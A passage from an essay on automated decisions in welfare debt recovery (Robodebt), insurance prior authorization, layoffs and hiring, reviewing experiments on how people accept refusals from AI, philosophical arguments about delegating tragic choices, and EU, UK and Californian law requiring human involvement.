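Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple rule rather than machine learning, was meant to recover welfare payments that people had supposedly received by understating their income. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

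It relied on *income averaging*. As ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains, officials averaged a person's income over the whole year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported earning nothing. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits, and had hidden A$13,000 in total.

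The rule could work for someone with a steady job all year, but many people on benefits don't have one. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide.

The scheme also made people prove that they did not owe a debt, when the government would usually have to prove that they did. This could mean finding payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who didn't respond could end up with a debt based on the average, so doing nothing could create an error, not just leave one in place as it does when an insurer wrongly denies a claim.

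Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts calculated by averaging might not comply with the law. Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University warned about averaging in 2017. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal also ruled against it in many cases, but the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A person who won at the tribunal could escape a debt, but officials kept using the same rule for everyone else.

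The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the method was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The commission also rejected as untrue Scott Morrison's testimony that he had been told averaging was established practice. Morrison was the minister responsible when the government adopted the scheme, and later became prime minister. The commission found that another minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly defended the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right", as the Goulburn Post reports. It recommended that the authorities consider criminal or civil action against several people, whose names it did not publish.

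Robodebt therefore had no responsibility gap. People had chosen the rule, and some had reason to know that it was wrong, but their decisions were hard for outsiders to see. A person disputing one debt could never have uncovered as much as the inquiry, which received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

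### How much of this is due to AI?

Robodebt shows that a government can produce wrong decisions on a huge scale without AI. Insurers also had a reason to deny claims long before they had software to help, because they keep the money they don't pay out. Delays can save them money without AI too. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher, told Tahir that prior authorization saves insurers money partly through the waiting and inconvenience it imposes on patients.

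The appeals data don't show a clear effect of AI either. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024, and the share of requests they denied was about the same in 2024 as in 2022. But some insurers were already using predictive software in 2019, so the data lack a clean pre-AI baseline. The figures also combine all services, so a doubling of denials for nursing care, like the one at UnitedHealthcare, might not be noticeable in a total that includes millions of requests for scans and injections.

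Financial incentives don't explain every high denial rate. In 2024, traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of the requests it reviewed under its older prior authorization programmes. That was a much higher rate than in Medicare Advantage, even though traditional Medicare's regional contractors did not earn a share of the savings. Those programmes covered a short list of services that officials thought were overused, so more of the requests may have warranted denial. The same could be true of WISeR. Virtix's high denial rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the payment scheme or the AI caused wrong denials.

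AI can also speed up approvals. Humata's chief executive told Tahir that its system immediately approves 88% of requests for which the clinical data support approval. When Innovaccer, the company covering Ohio, could not finish its software before the trial began, it told CMS that it would approve every request until the software was ready, so patients there might have faced a greater risk of denial once it was finished.

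AI's largest effect may be on how many decisions an organisation thinks it can afford to question. Reviewing a claim costs money, so an insurer may pay a small bill without reviewing it, as Cigna often did before PxDx. If software makes reviews cheap, the insurer can save money by checking many more bills, and it will wrongly deny more of them even if its error rate stays the same. A CMS planning document from June 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to WISeR, though Sutton has since said the agency is not currently considering any changes to the list.

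WISeR introduced advance approval, payment from savings and AI at the same time, so these causes can't be separated as it stands. CMS could learn more by paying some of the companies a fixed fee per review and having clinicians decide a random selection of requests without seeing the AI's recommendation. Independent doctors would then need to check a sample of the denials, including those that nobody appealed.

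## How recipients take bad news from an AI

Few people appeal when an insurer turns them down, and illness or lack of money may be only part of the reason. Some may accept a wrong decision because they believe that a machine made it and that a machine has no motive to be unfair. Several experiments support this idea, though in others people felt that an AI had reduced them to a number.

### A refusal with nobody to resent

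Chao and Choi ran six experiments with more than 2,500 participants, including business students in Asia and working adults from the United States and elsewhere. Participants imagined a dispute at work with a bonus or promotion at stake. In some versions a colleague had taken credit for their work, and in others they had caused an accident. A human manager or an AI system then decided for or against them.

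The research paper *For me or against me?* found that participants who won thought the decision was fair whoever made it. Those who lost thought it was fairer when it came from the AI, and they were more willing to accept it and less inclined to question or appeal it. The paper attributes this to a belief that AI is unemotional. An employee passed over by her manager can suspect a grudge or office politics, but she is less likely to suspect either when software makes the decision.

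The effect depended on that belief. When the researchers reminded participants that AI often copies human bias, those who lost reacted to the AI much as they did to a manager.

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found that customers responded better to a worse-than-expected offer from an AI than from a human, and were more likely to buy. In one of their examples, a passenger takes a ride downtown and is then quoted three times the price for the trip home. Customers generally don't think a machine is being greedy, so they have less reason to punish the company. For the same reason, they give an AI less credit for a generous offer. Making an AI look more humanlike leads people to see stronger intentions behind its offers.

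Garvey and colleagues advise marketers to use AI for bad news such as cancellations and rejections, and to leave good news to people. They acknowledge an ethical problem, because a company could use AI to get around customers' resistance to poor offers.

### Fewer objections, fewer corrections

Chao and Choi's participants accepted decisions more readily when an AI had made them, though they had no evidence that the AI had judged their case any better. This would do little harm if the AI really were fairer, but the same trust would also lead people to accept the decisions of a bad system.

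For example, the support technician in the firm that cut fifty jobs might reason correctly that a program counting tickets has no grudge against her, and decide not to appeal even though the count left out the time she spent training colleagues.

Suppose ten of the fifty layoffs were mistakes. If managers had chosen the names, five of the ten might have appealed and won. If having software choose the names means that only two appeal, three more people wrongly lose their jobs. The directors also see complaints fall from five to two and may conclude that the software is more accurate than the managers, even though it made just as many mistakes.

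This weakens accountability, because the recipient is often the only person with both a reason to question the decision and the facts of the case. Chao and Choi warn that the main risk is "not rebellion, but resignation". They recommend that employers provide explanations, formal appeals and human review, and audit the system even if nobody complains. However, an employer that wants a quiet layoff has little incentive to include a reminder about AI bias in the notice.

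### Reduced to a number

Older research found much more resistance. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports five studies, including one in which 199 people read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. They rated the process 4.92 out of 7 for fairness when managers chose the employees and 4.21 when an algorithm did. The gap did not differ significantly between promotions and layoffs.

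Participants thought the algorithm used more factors than the managers did but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude. Newman and colleagues call this perceived *reductionism*, the belief that an algorithm reduces people to numbers and leaves out the context that gives those numbers meaning.

The gap was much smaller in a larger study of 1,654 employees at a private university. The employees read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay, and rated its fairness 3.52 if a human resources team ran it and 3.35 if an algorithm did. The criteria made slightly more difference. Employees rated the process 3.30 if it used numbers such as hours worked and 3.58 if it used qualities such as leadership. They may therefore also resent a human manager who judges them only by numbers.

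Newman and colleagues also tested two ways of making an algorithm seem fairer. In a study of annual bonuses, they told some participants that human resources staff could adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10%. Participants judged this process about as fair as the algorithm alone, and less fair than having staff make the decision themselves with the option of consulting an algorithm. In another study, giving students more detail about the criteria as they prepared for a video interview made a human's evaluation seem fairer to them, but not an algorithm's.

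None of these participants had just received bad news about themselves. The university employees judged a policy that their own employer might adopt, and the students gave their views before anyone was due to evaluate them. In the studies of layoffs and bonuses, participants judged a company from the outside. These results are better evidence of how staff would react to an announcement that AI will help choose people for layoffs than of how the people chosen would react.

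In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), Bankins, Formosa and colleagues put participants closer to the recipient's position by asking 446 North Americans to imagine that a manager or an AI had made a decision about them, such as whether to hire, promote or fire them. The table shows the average ratings.

| What participants rated | Bad news from a human | Bad news from an AI | Good news from a human | Good news from an AI |
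|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being treated with respect (1–5) | 3.06 | 2.92 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Trust in the decision-maker (1–5) | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.78 | 3.31 |
| Feeling dehumanised (1–5) | 3.05 | 3.62 | 2.53 | 3.42 |
| Whether it was appropriate for them to decide (1–7) | 4.55 | 3.54 | 5.49 | 4.41 |

When the news was bad, participants felt about equally disrespected by a human manager and an AI, and the small difference could be due to chance. The human manager earned much more respect than the AI only when the news was good. *Thumbs Up or Down*, which reports eleven studies of consumers, found something similar. People reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human, but the gap was smaller for rejections.

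People reported feeling more dehumanised by good news from an AI than by bad news from a manager. Someone could therefore regard an AI's refusal as impartial and still find it degrading, so Chao and Choi's findings don't necessarily contradict those of Bankins and colleagues. A company that judges people's reactions only by the number of appeals would miss this harm.

### Losing a job to an AI's decision

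According to stol.it, Freisinger and Schneider also gave participants four scenarios and asked whether they would accept a dismissal decided by a human or by an AI. About 36% accepted the AI's decisions. In interviews, people who favoured the AI said it was fair and better at analysing large amounts of data, but 56% of interviewees rejected its decisions as "heartless".

Freisinger and Schneider write in a 2021 conference abstract that people affected by a layoff "do not generally prefer humans to AI". This is compatible with the low acceptance figure of 36%, because people might dislike being dismissed by anyone. That figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding one for human decisions, which stol.it does not report.

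The interviewees also objected that an AI cannot take responsibility for the consequences, and they expected a human decision-maker to do so personally. Better software would not answer this objection. A director who explained the layoff in person might partly answer it, even if an AI had chosen whom to lay off, but the interviewees might then ask what she herself had decided.

### When the outcome was real

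In the studies with real outcomes, people did not take bad news better from an AI, though much less than a job was at stake. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) analysed a month-long experiment at a large financial company in Asia. Each day, 265 new call-centre employees who collected overdue loan payments received an email that listed mistakes in their calls and suggested what to say instead.

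The company randomly assigned employees to get this feedback from an AI or a manager. It separately randomised which of the two it named as the source, so about half the employees were told the wrong one. This made it possible to separate the quality of the feedback from employees' reaction to the label.

Employees who got the AI's feedback performed 12.9% better than those who got a manager's. The AI found more mistakes and made more suggestions for correcting each one. But employees told the feedback came from an AI performed 5.4% worse than those told it came from a manager, whatever its true source. They trusted the feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them.

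An employer could therefore get the most work out of these employees by using AI and hiding it, but Tong and colleagues don't recommend this. They suggest that companies explain how and why they use the system, and perhaps start with longer-serving staff, who were less affected by the label. The evidence for that last suggestion is thin, because everyone in the experiment was still on probation and the average employee had been there three months.

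The experiment measured employees' work but not their objections, so it cannot show whether they would have challenged the AI less often than a manager. People may also react differently to criticism of a phone call than to being dismissed, and the company left decisions about promotion and dismissal to its human resources department. But the results are a reason not to assume that employees who don't complain are content, since those who distrust a system may put in less effort instead.

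Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, studied a more direct kind of refusal. They put 556 Americans into teams of three to work out which of five cartoon suspects was a robber. A manager, described as either a human or an AI, then chose one member of each team for a £0.50 bonus, which was more than a quarter of what participants earned for the twelve-minute task.

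People who missed out generally rated their manager as less trustworthy, competent and fair than they had expected. Ratings fell most for AI managers presented as female. Among men, the drop varied significantly with the type of manager, but among women the differences could have been due to chance. People who thought they had contributed more than their teammates were especially critical when they missed out, whether the manager was human or AI. Women in this position marked human managers down more than AI ones.

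The experiment therefore does not support the idea that people generally take a refusal better from a machine. Its finding about female AI managers is tentative because, if the groups were about equal in size, only around 30 men missed out on the bonus under each of the six kinds of manager. The managers did not exist, and the bonus went to a team member chosen at random, regardless of contribution. Participants who missed out had no way to appeal.

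### Why the findings differ

The age of the studies doesn't explain why their findings disagree. Newman, Bankins, Tong, Garvey and their colleagues all published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Until then, many people would have pictured an algorithm as a formula rather than something that could discuss their case. Yet Garvey and colleagues found that people took bad news better from an AI, and the newer experiments by Chao and Choi and by Cui and Yasseri have conflicting results.

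People's reactions depend partly on the type of task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Lee in which people thought algorithms and humans were about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling. They thought algorithms were less fair at tasks such as hiring and evaluating work, and found the experience dehumanising. But Chao and Choi's participants preferred an AI's unfavourable decision about a promotion, which isn't a mechanical task. Choung, Seberger and David (2023), in *When AI is Perceived to Be Fairer than a Human*, reported a similar preference for job applications.

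The kind of unfairness people expect may matter more. In a quarrel with a colleague, an employee is likely to worry that the manager will take sides, so an unemotional judge is attractive. When her leadership potential is being assessed, she may worry more that the assessor will miss something about her. A layoff raises both worries. On this view, a person who thinks her boss dislikes her would be relieved to hear that software made the choice, while the technician who spent the spring training colleagues would want the decision made by someone who had noticed that work. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

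The AI's role could matter too. In Chao and Choi's experiments it made the decision, and in the call centre it assessed the work but had no say over dismissals. An AI that only delivers the directors' decision is a different case. Garvey and colleagues suggest that companies could use AI just to disclose bad news. That may not help, because they explain that people go easier on an AI when they see no selfish motive behind its offer, and an employee who knows that the directors chose to dismiss her can still see a selfish motive behind their choice. In Garofalo's experiment, recipients punished an unfair decision more when a human spokesperson announced it. An AI messenger might provoke the same reaction, though these studies did not test an AI announcing a layoff that people had decided on.

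### What job seekers choose in advance

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) provide the newest evidence in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what safeguards they offered.

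Job seekers were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a hiring system if a human made the decision than if AI alone did. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% raised the likelihood by about 29 points. Job seekers therefore valued a human decision-maker about as much as sparing one in five qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. The right to human review of a rejection added 16 points, an explanation 13, and an independent audit for bias 7.

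Participants valued an appeal about equally whatever the system's error rate. If they had valued appeals only as a way to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people partly value such rights for their own sake, although participants did not know how well the appeals worked.

Job seekers were nearly as keen on having AI screen applicants before a human decides among those who pass (26 points) as on having AI only make suggestions (29 points). Under the screening system, however, no human decides on the applicants who fail the AI's screening. An employer could truthfully advertise that people make its hiring decisions even if software issued most of the rejections. Many applicants might be satisfied with that description and learn what it meant only after being rejected, if at all.

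These choices were hypothetical, and nobody had been rejected. Together with Chao and Choi's results, they suggest that people may insist beforehand on a right to appeal, then decide not to appeal because a machine rejected them. If so, an employer could offer the right at little cost, but it would correct few mistakes.

### People who have really lost a job

Very little of this evidence comes from people who were dismissed or refused something with an AI's help. The drivers and engineers who went to court had real losses, but that group includes only people who did not accept the decision.

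O'Bannon (2026), in *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role*, reports survey results showing that most of the workers who believed AI played a role in their layoffs had never been told so. Those who only suspected it outnumbered those with direct confirmation by 9 percentage points. If these two groups make up the whole 53%, about 31% of the laid-off workers surveyed suspected it and 22% had confirmation.

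The suspicions may be wrong, and "played a role" could mean that AI took over the work, not that it picked the person. The figures also don't show whether these workers thought the decision was fair or tried to challenge it. But they do show a limit of the experiments, in which researchers nearly always tell participants who made the decision. An employee who doesn't know that software scored her has no reason to ask what it measured, and may blame a manager who didn't pick her.

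## Whether people should be spared the burden

Managers may lose sleep over layoffs for which employees wrongly blame them. Handing such work to software can help managers escape blame, but it can also be humane. The arguments for doing so are based on the harm the work does to managers, the nature of some moral choices, and the hope that software will choose more fairly.

### What the work does to managers

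*Managers' reactions to implementing layoffs* (Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg, 2006) surveyed 410 managers, some of whom had handed out layoff notices between 2000 and 2003. Those who had done so reported more health problems, worse sleep, a stronger wish to quit and more *depersonalization*, a sense of detachment from other people that often accompanies burnout. According to *Harsh Reality HR on the Edge as Economic Downturn Layoffs Generate Stress*, their complaints included ulcers, headaches and heart trouble up to three years after the layoffs.

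Emotional exhaustion statistically accounted for all of the link between issuing notices and health problems, and part of the link with poor sleep. But job security showed a similar pattern. Managers who issue notices often work at shrinking firms and may fear for their own jobs, and software would not remove that fear. The managers also reported their own symptoms and were not randomly assigned to issue notices. Still, the findings fit earlier research on people who carry out layoffs. They also suggest that sparing managers might help the employees who receive notices, since a manager who has become detached from other people is unlikely to treat the next employee well.

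### Danaher on tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that it can be good if nobody is responsible for certain *tragic choices*, in which moral obligations conflict and cannot all be satisfied. For example, a physician with two dying patients and one ventilator has a duty to each but must fail one of them.

Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. They argue that the physician can't have a duty to save both patients, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Others say she should work out which patient would gain more years of healthy life, and that her duty to save that patient overrides her duty to save the other. Danaher replies with a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone who thinks she married on a Friday drops that belief when she learns it was a Saturday. But someone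 who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York may still want New York after picking Aruba. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires. On this view, the physician may have chosen well and still regret what she failed to do for the patient who died.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that it isn't tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or hand it to someone else. Handing it to another person may only move the distress, as happens when Facebook's content moderators look at traumatic posts so that users don't have to. Present-day machines presumably feel no distress, so delegating to them could reduce the total. But this works only if people accept that nobody has to take responsibility for the outcome. A physician who delegates a choice to a machine is no better off if people still hold her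 responsible for the result.

Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take the competing obligations into account. He also warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral judgements.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating does not reduce responsibility at all. Hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget chose to do so and remain responsible for the result. Danaher answers with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. Their decision to go to the arbitrator can be blameless even if the division is open to criticism. He adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, whether or not they delegate it.

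That last reply makes the machine less important, because if the physician deserves no blame for choosing between two equal patients, she deserves none when she makes the choice herself. The machine may spare her from feeling guilty, but it doesn't remove any responsibility she should have had. But if one choice was clearly better, the reply doesn't apply and Di Nucci's objection stands.

An organisation could also call an ordinary decision tragic to avoid answering for it. Danaher therefore proposes that people openly discuss whether a choice really is tragic before delegating it. Someone has to make that judgement and defend it, so even his proposal requires accountability before the choice is delegated. He also suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, notes that Danaher focuses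 more on moral responsibility than on legal liability.

### Would software choose more fairly?

A manager who chooses whom to lay off may protect friends or act on prejudice. Kalev's *How You Downsize Is Who You Downsize* (2014) describes an old argument that formal rules restrain such bias, and cites studies in which such rules reduced racial and gender inequality in hiring and promotion. Software can apply a rule to thousands of people without tiring or making exceptions for friends. Danaher reports an argument by Kleinberg and colleagues that programming a decision forces an organisation to state compromises that a person could leave vague.

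Kalev's own results show that consistency isn't enough. The study followed 327 American workplaces that had cut more than 10% of their staff. When employers chose whom to lay off by position, white women's estimated share of management at a typical workplace fell from 20% to 15%, and Black managers' share from 4.4% to 3.7%. The rule did not mention sex or race, but women and minority managers more often held the less secure jobs. When employers used individual performance evaluations, the shares hardly changed.

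Those figures show that a rule can be impartial towards individuals and still repeat an old disadvantage. They measure diversity, so we can't use them to judge which method kept the best managers. An AI system that scores each employee separately might avoid the problem with position rules, but it could learn a similar bias from past ratings.

The argument that software is more accurate is also hard to reconcile with Danaher's. A list of names can be more accurate only if some choices are better than others. In that case, the choice isn't tragic in the way the physician's is, and a director who relies on a bad list has made a mistake. Better accuracy is a good reason to consult software, but it doesn't excuse the director from explaining the result.

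### What the recipient is owed

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026), an article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argues that people subject to a life-changing decision are owed *recognition respect*, the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent. A person must therefore consider what the decision means for the particular recipient, endorse it and bear its moral weight. Susienka argues that even a perfectly accurate AI system would not be enough, because it could produce the same answer but could not do any of these things.

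Susienka focuses on people whose roles give them duties to particular others, such as doctors and judges, and also mentions patients whose insurers refuse to cover life-saving treatment. Employers are not among the main examples, though a manager who has supervised someone for years arguably has a similar duty. Susienka also argues that people who hand over such choices harm their own dignity, because they stop exercising moral judgement and stop asking whether the rules they apply are good.

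A doctor's prognosis relies on what happened to similar patients, and it can be very useful to the patient who receives it. The argument therefore goes too far in claiming that statistical predictions reveal nothing about an individual case because they treat people as members of a group. The more convincing point is that someone still has to decide whether the prediction fits this patient and what to do about it.

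A human decision doesn't guarantee recognition either. Cigna doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, so patients got only a human signature. It is hard to check whether a decision-maker feels the burden of a case, but an appeal body can check whether she knew the facts and can defend what she did. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer it. The article leaves the public to decide where a right to a human decision should apply.

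*From Delegation to Moral Abdication* (Mühlhoff, 2026) classifies uses of large language models by how much judgement the user hands over and how much control the user keeps over the information the model draws on. A manager who gives a chatbot attendance records to tabulate has delegated a task. If she asks it whom to dismiss, she has handed over the judgement, and she may not know what the answer is based on.

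Mühlhoff argues that a model remains a tool only if its user controls that information, judges independently, and can justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, delegation risks becoming *moral abdication*. In one of Mühlhoff's case studies, on ending contracts in public administration, the interface and the way an institution presents a system can hide how much judgement the system has taken over.

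Danaher and Mühlhoff disagree most clearly about opaque systems. Danaher thinks it may sometimes be better not to know how a machine weighed a tragic choice, because knowing the details would bring the burden back. On Mühlhoff's account, a user who doesn't know how the machine weighed the choice may be unable to justify the result. Danaher's own conditions support Mühlhoff's view, since it is hard to be confident that a system takes the competing obligations into account if nobody can see how it does so.

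### Does discomfort make decisions better?

A director who dreads a layoff may look harder for a way to avoid it. The best evidence for this is *Not in My Community* (Bassanini, Brunello and Caroli, 2017), which studied more than 5,000 multi-site French firms from 2003 to 2007. Within the same firm, sites further from headquarters had higher dismissal rates.

Bassanini and colleagues explain this with a model in which chief executives care about their reputation where they work and usually live:

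perceived cost of a dismissal = financial cost + social cost to the chief executive

Suppose keeping an employee would lose the firm €20,000, while dismissing her would cost €15,000. An executive who considers only money will dismiss her. But if the executive minds the neighbours' disapproval as much as losing another €10,000, dismissing her will seem as bad as losing €25,000, so the executive will keep her.

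The effect of distance was stronger where the firm was a larger employer around its headquarters, and where the local community gave less to charity and so presumably cared less about job losses elsewhere. Distance could also matter because head office knows less about remote sites, but social pressure explains both patterns better.

This is good evidence that discomfort restrains dismissals, but the restraint is uneven. It protects people near headquarters and does little for equally good workers far away. The study also can't show that the dismissals executives avoided were unnecessary, and it did not test AI. If software made executives feel more distant from the people they dismiss, the study's model would predict more dismissals.

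Kalev found evidence that decision-makers re-examine their choices when they expect to have to explain them. When an in-house legal department reviewed the plans, layoffs by position no longer reduced the share of Black managers, though they still reduced the share of white women. Reviews by outside lawyers had no measurable effect. One executive who was cutting 26 engineering jobs described checking that the plan was not "automatically wiping out every female we hired in the last five years". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Considering a workforce reduction?*, Kalev also advises executives to look at the diversity figures before a layoff, because this reminds them that they can move or retrain people.

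Such a review works if the executive knows that somebody will question the list, whether or not she suffers over it. Kalev's results therefore support holding decision-makers accountable more than making them uncomfortable, and they don't show that either one leads decision-makers to check the facts of individual cases.

Discomfort can also make people look away, as it did in Clair and Dufresne's research. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests, but does not test, making oversight of AI take a little more effort so that people don't approve its output without thinking. It warns that too many requests for approval would have the opposite effect.

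### Two patients and fifty jobs

Suppose two patients of the same age, with the same chance of recovery, need a hospital's last ventilator. For the firm of 1,000 people that cut fifty jobs, suppose the cut saves $3 million a year and about sixty employees leave every year anyway.

| Premise | The two patients | The fifty jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Every option fails someone to whom the decider has a duty | Yes | No, since a hiring freeze would dismiss nobody |
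| Making or delivering the decision harms people | Probably | Probably, at least for the managers who deliver the news |
| Software could choose more accurately | No, because neither choice is better | Perhaps, when selecting the fifty |
| The recipient is owed a person who bears the weight | Yes, but that person could draw lots | Yes |
| Discomfort could lead to a better decision | Only while another ventilator might be found | Yes, by prompting a search for alternatives |

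Danaher's argument works well for the patients, but the hospital hardly needs AI, because the physician could toss a coin. Danaher accepts that lotteries are often suitable, and thinks machines are more useful when there are many unequal considerations, as when dividing money between hospitals. But then someone has to decide how much each consideration counts, and it becomes harder to claim that no answer is better than another.

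Drawing lots would also address much of Susienka's and Mühlhoff's concern. The physician has judged that the patients are equal, and she can justify the draw and explain it to the family in person. Once she has confirmed that no other ventilator is available, more anguish will not help anybody. Whoever decided how many ventilators to buy should still have to explain that decision.

The directors have no such defence. If departures are spread evenly over the year and the firm can retrain people to fill the important vacancies, a hiring freeze would remove fifty jobs in ten months. Each job would last five months longer on average, at $5,000 a month, so waiting would cost $1.25 million before counting any savings on severance pay. The directors might have a good reason not to spend that much, but they have to weigh the cost against fifty people's livelihoods. An AI system that only selects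 names will not do this for them, and even a perfectly fair list would not show that the layoff was necessary.

The managers who deliver the news still deserve help, since they may suffer for a decision they opposed. Management-Issues' *Don't let the dark side of recession take you* reports that employers often overlook them when planning support. A fairer process might help too. *Procedural fairness, managers' self-esteem, and managerial behaviors following layoff* links unfair procedures to low self-esteem more strongly among managers than among other staff. Employers could offer support and a fairer process without making it easier for directors to order the layoff.

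Many real layoffs fall between these cases. A firm close to bankruptcy may have to cut fifty jobs, but it can still choose the wrong people to dismiss. It may also have two equally good technicians and money to keep only one. Drawing lots between them would be defensible, and more honest than dismissing one because she closed three fewer tickets in a year.

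## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

A director who draws lots between two equally good technicians can at least explain what she did, though in most of the United States she wouldn't have to. Employment there is usually *at will*, meaning that an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Employers in most European countries need a reason that would satisfy a court or tribunal. American and European legislators have added rules for decisions made with software. Nearly all of these rules rely on a person, but some require that person to make the decision, while others only require them to check the result or be available afterwards.

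Six laws bear most directly on layoffs, refused claims and stopped benefits.

| Law | Decisions it covers | Status in December 2026 | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Any decision with legal or similarly serious effects | In force since 2018 | Data protection authorities, courts |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | The same | New decision rules in force since February 2026 | Data protection regulator, courts |
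| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Decisions about people who work through apps | Four of 27 states met the deadline | Data protection authorities, for the rules on algorithms |
| AI Act (EU) | Decisions made with "high-risk" AI | Main duties postponed to December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities |
| SB 1120 (California) | Health insurers' refusals on medical grounds | In force since January 2025 | State insurance regulators |
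| SB 947 (California) | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Signed, starts in July 2027 | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors |

### When has a machine made the decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

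Under guidelines that European data protection regulators finalised in 2018, a signature alone from the human resources director would not take all fifty layoffs outside Article 22, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The regulators say the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely passes on the machine's output, the regulators still consider the decision solely automated. The Amsterdam court applied much the same standard when it found Uber's reviews in Kraków little more than symbolic.

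In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the agency gave a general outline, called the details a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court disagreed because the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

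The ruling makes it harder to use a human reviewer to disguise an automated decision, because the court considered what the lender relied on as well as who gave the final answer. If an outside supplier scores a firm's employees and the firm dismisses the fifty with the lowest scores, the supplier could no longer be sure of escaping Article 22 by pointing out that a director signed the dismissals.

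The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. The case was an easy example because the German court that referred it had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. A director who struck three names off a list of fifty would be harder to classify. Her 94% agreement with the software could mean that she reviewed the list carefully and found few mistakes, or that she barely looked and missed many. SCHUFA and the lender were also separate organisations, whereas an employer that scores its own staff already holds all the information needed to explain the result. A court might therefore see less reason to treat the employer's score itself as a decision.

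The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act puts into law something close to the European regulators' interpretation of Article 22, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

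But the Act also removes most of the ban. An employer can now let software alone choose whom to lay off, as long as the employer tells those people about the decision and lets them object, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so an employer that counted sick leave in its scoring could still break the law.

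An employer in this position can let the dismissals take effect without even a nominal human reviewer, as long as it provides a person for employees who object. If British employees behave like the participants in Chao and Choi's experiments, fewer of them will object to a decision made by a machine than to one made by a person.

### A duty to have a person decide

One stated aim of the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) is accountability in algorithmic management. It covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, but not people in ordinary offices or warehouses. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) sets out the directive's main rules on algorithms. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract. Workers can also ask for an explanation,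 speak to a contact person and request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.

A platform cannot avoid this rule by obtaining a worker's consent, although consent is sometimes enough under Article 22. If the directive had applied to Amazon Flex in Phoenix, Stephen Normandin could have told somebody about the locked gates. He might still have lost his contract in the same way, because the directive doesn't define what it means for a human to take a decision. On a literal reading, a manager who clicks "approve" on a list of low-rated drivers has taken a decision about each driver.

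The directive's rules on oversight give a court more to check. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety and health at work, platforms must assign enough staff to oversight, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the right to override the software. The directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing this work. A platform that graded its reviewers on how many cases they cleared, as Cigna did with its doctors, might have trouble showing that it met these conditions. But a platform could also employ trained people with full authority who almost never use it.

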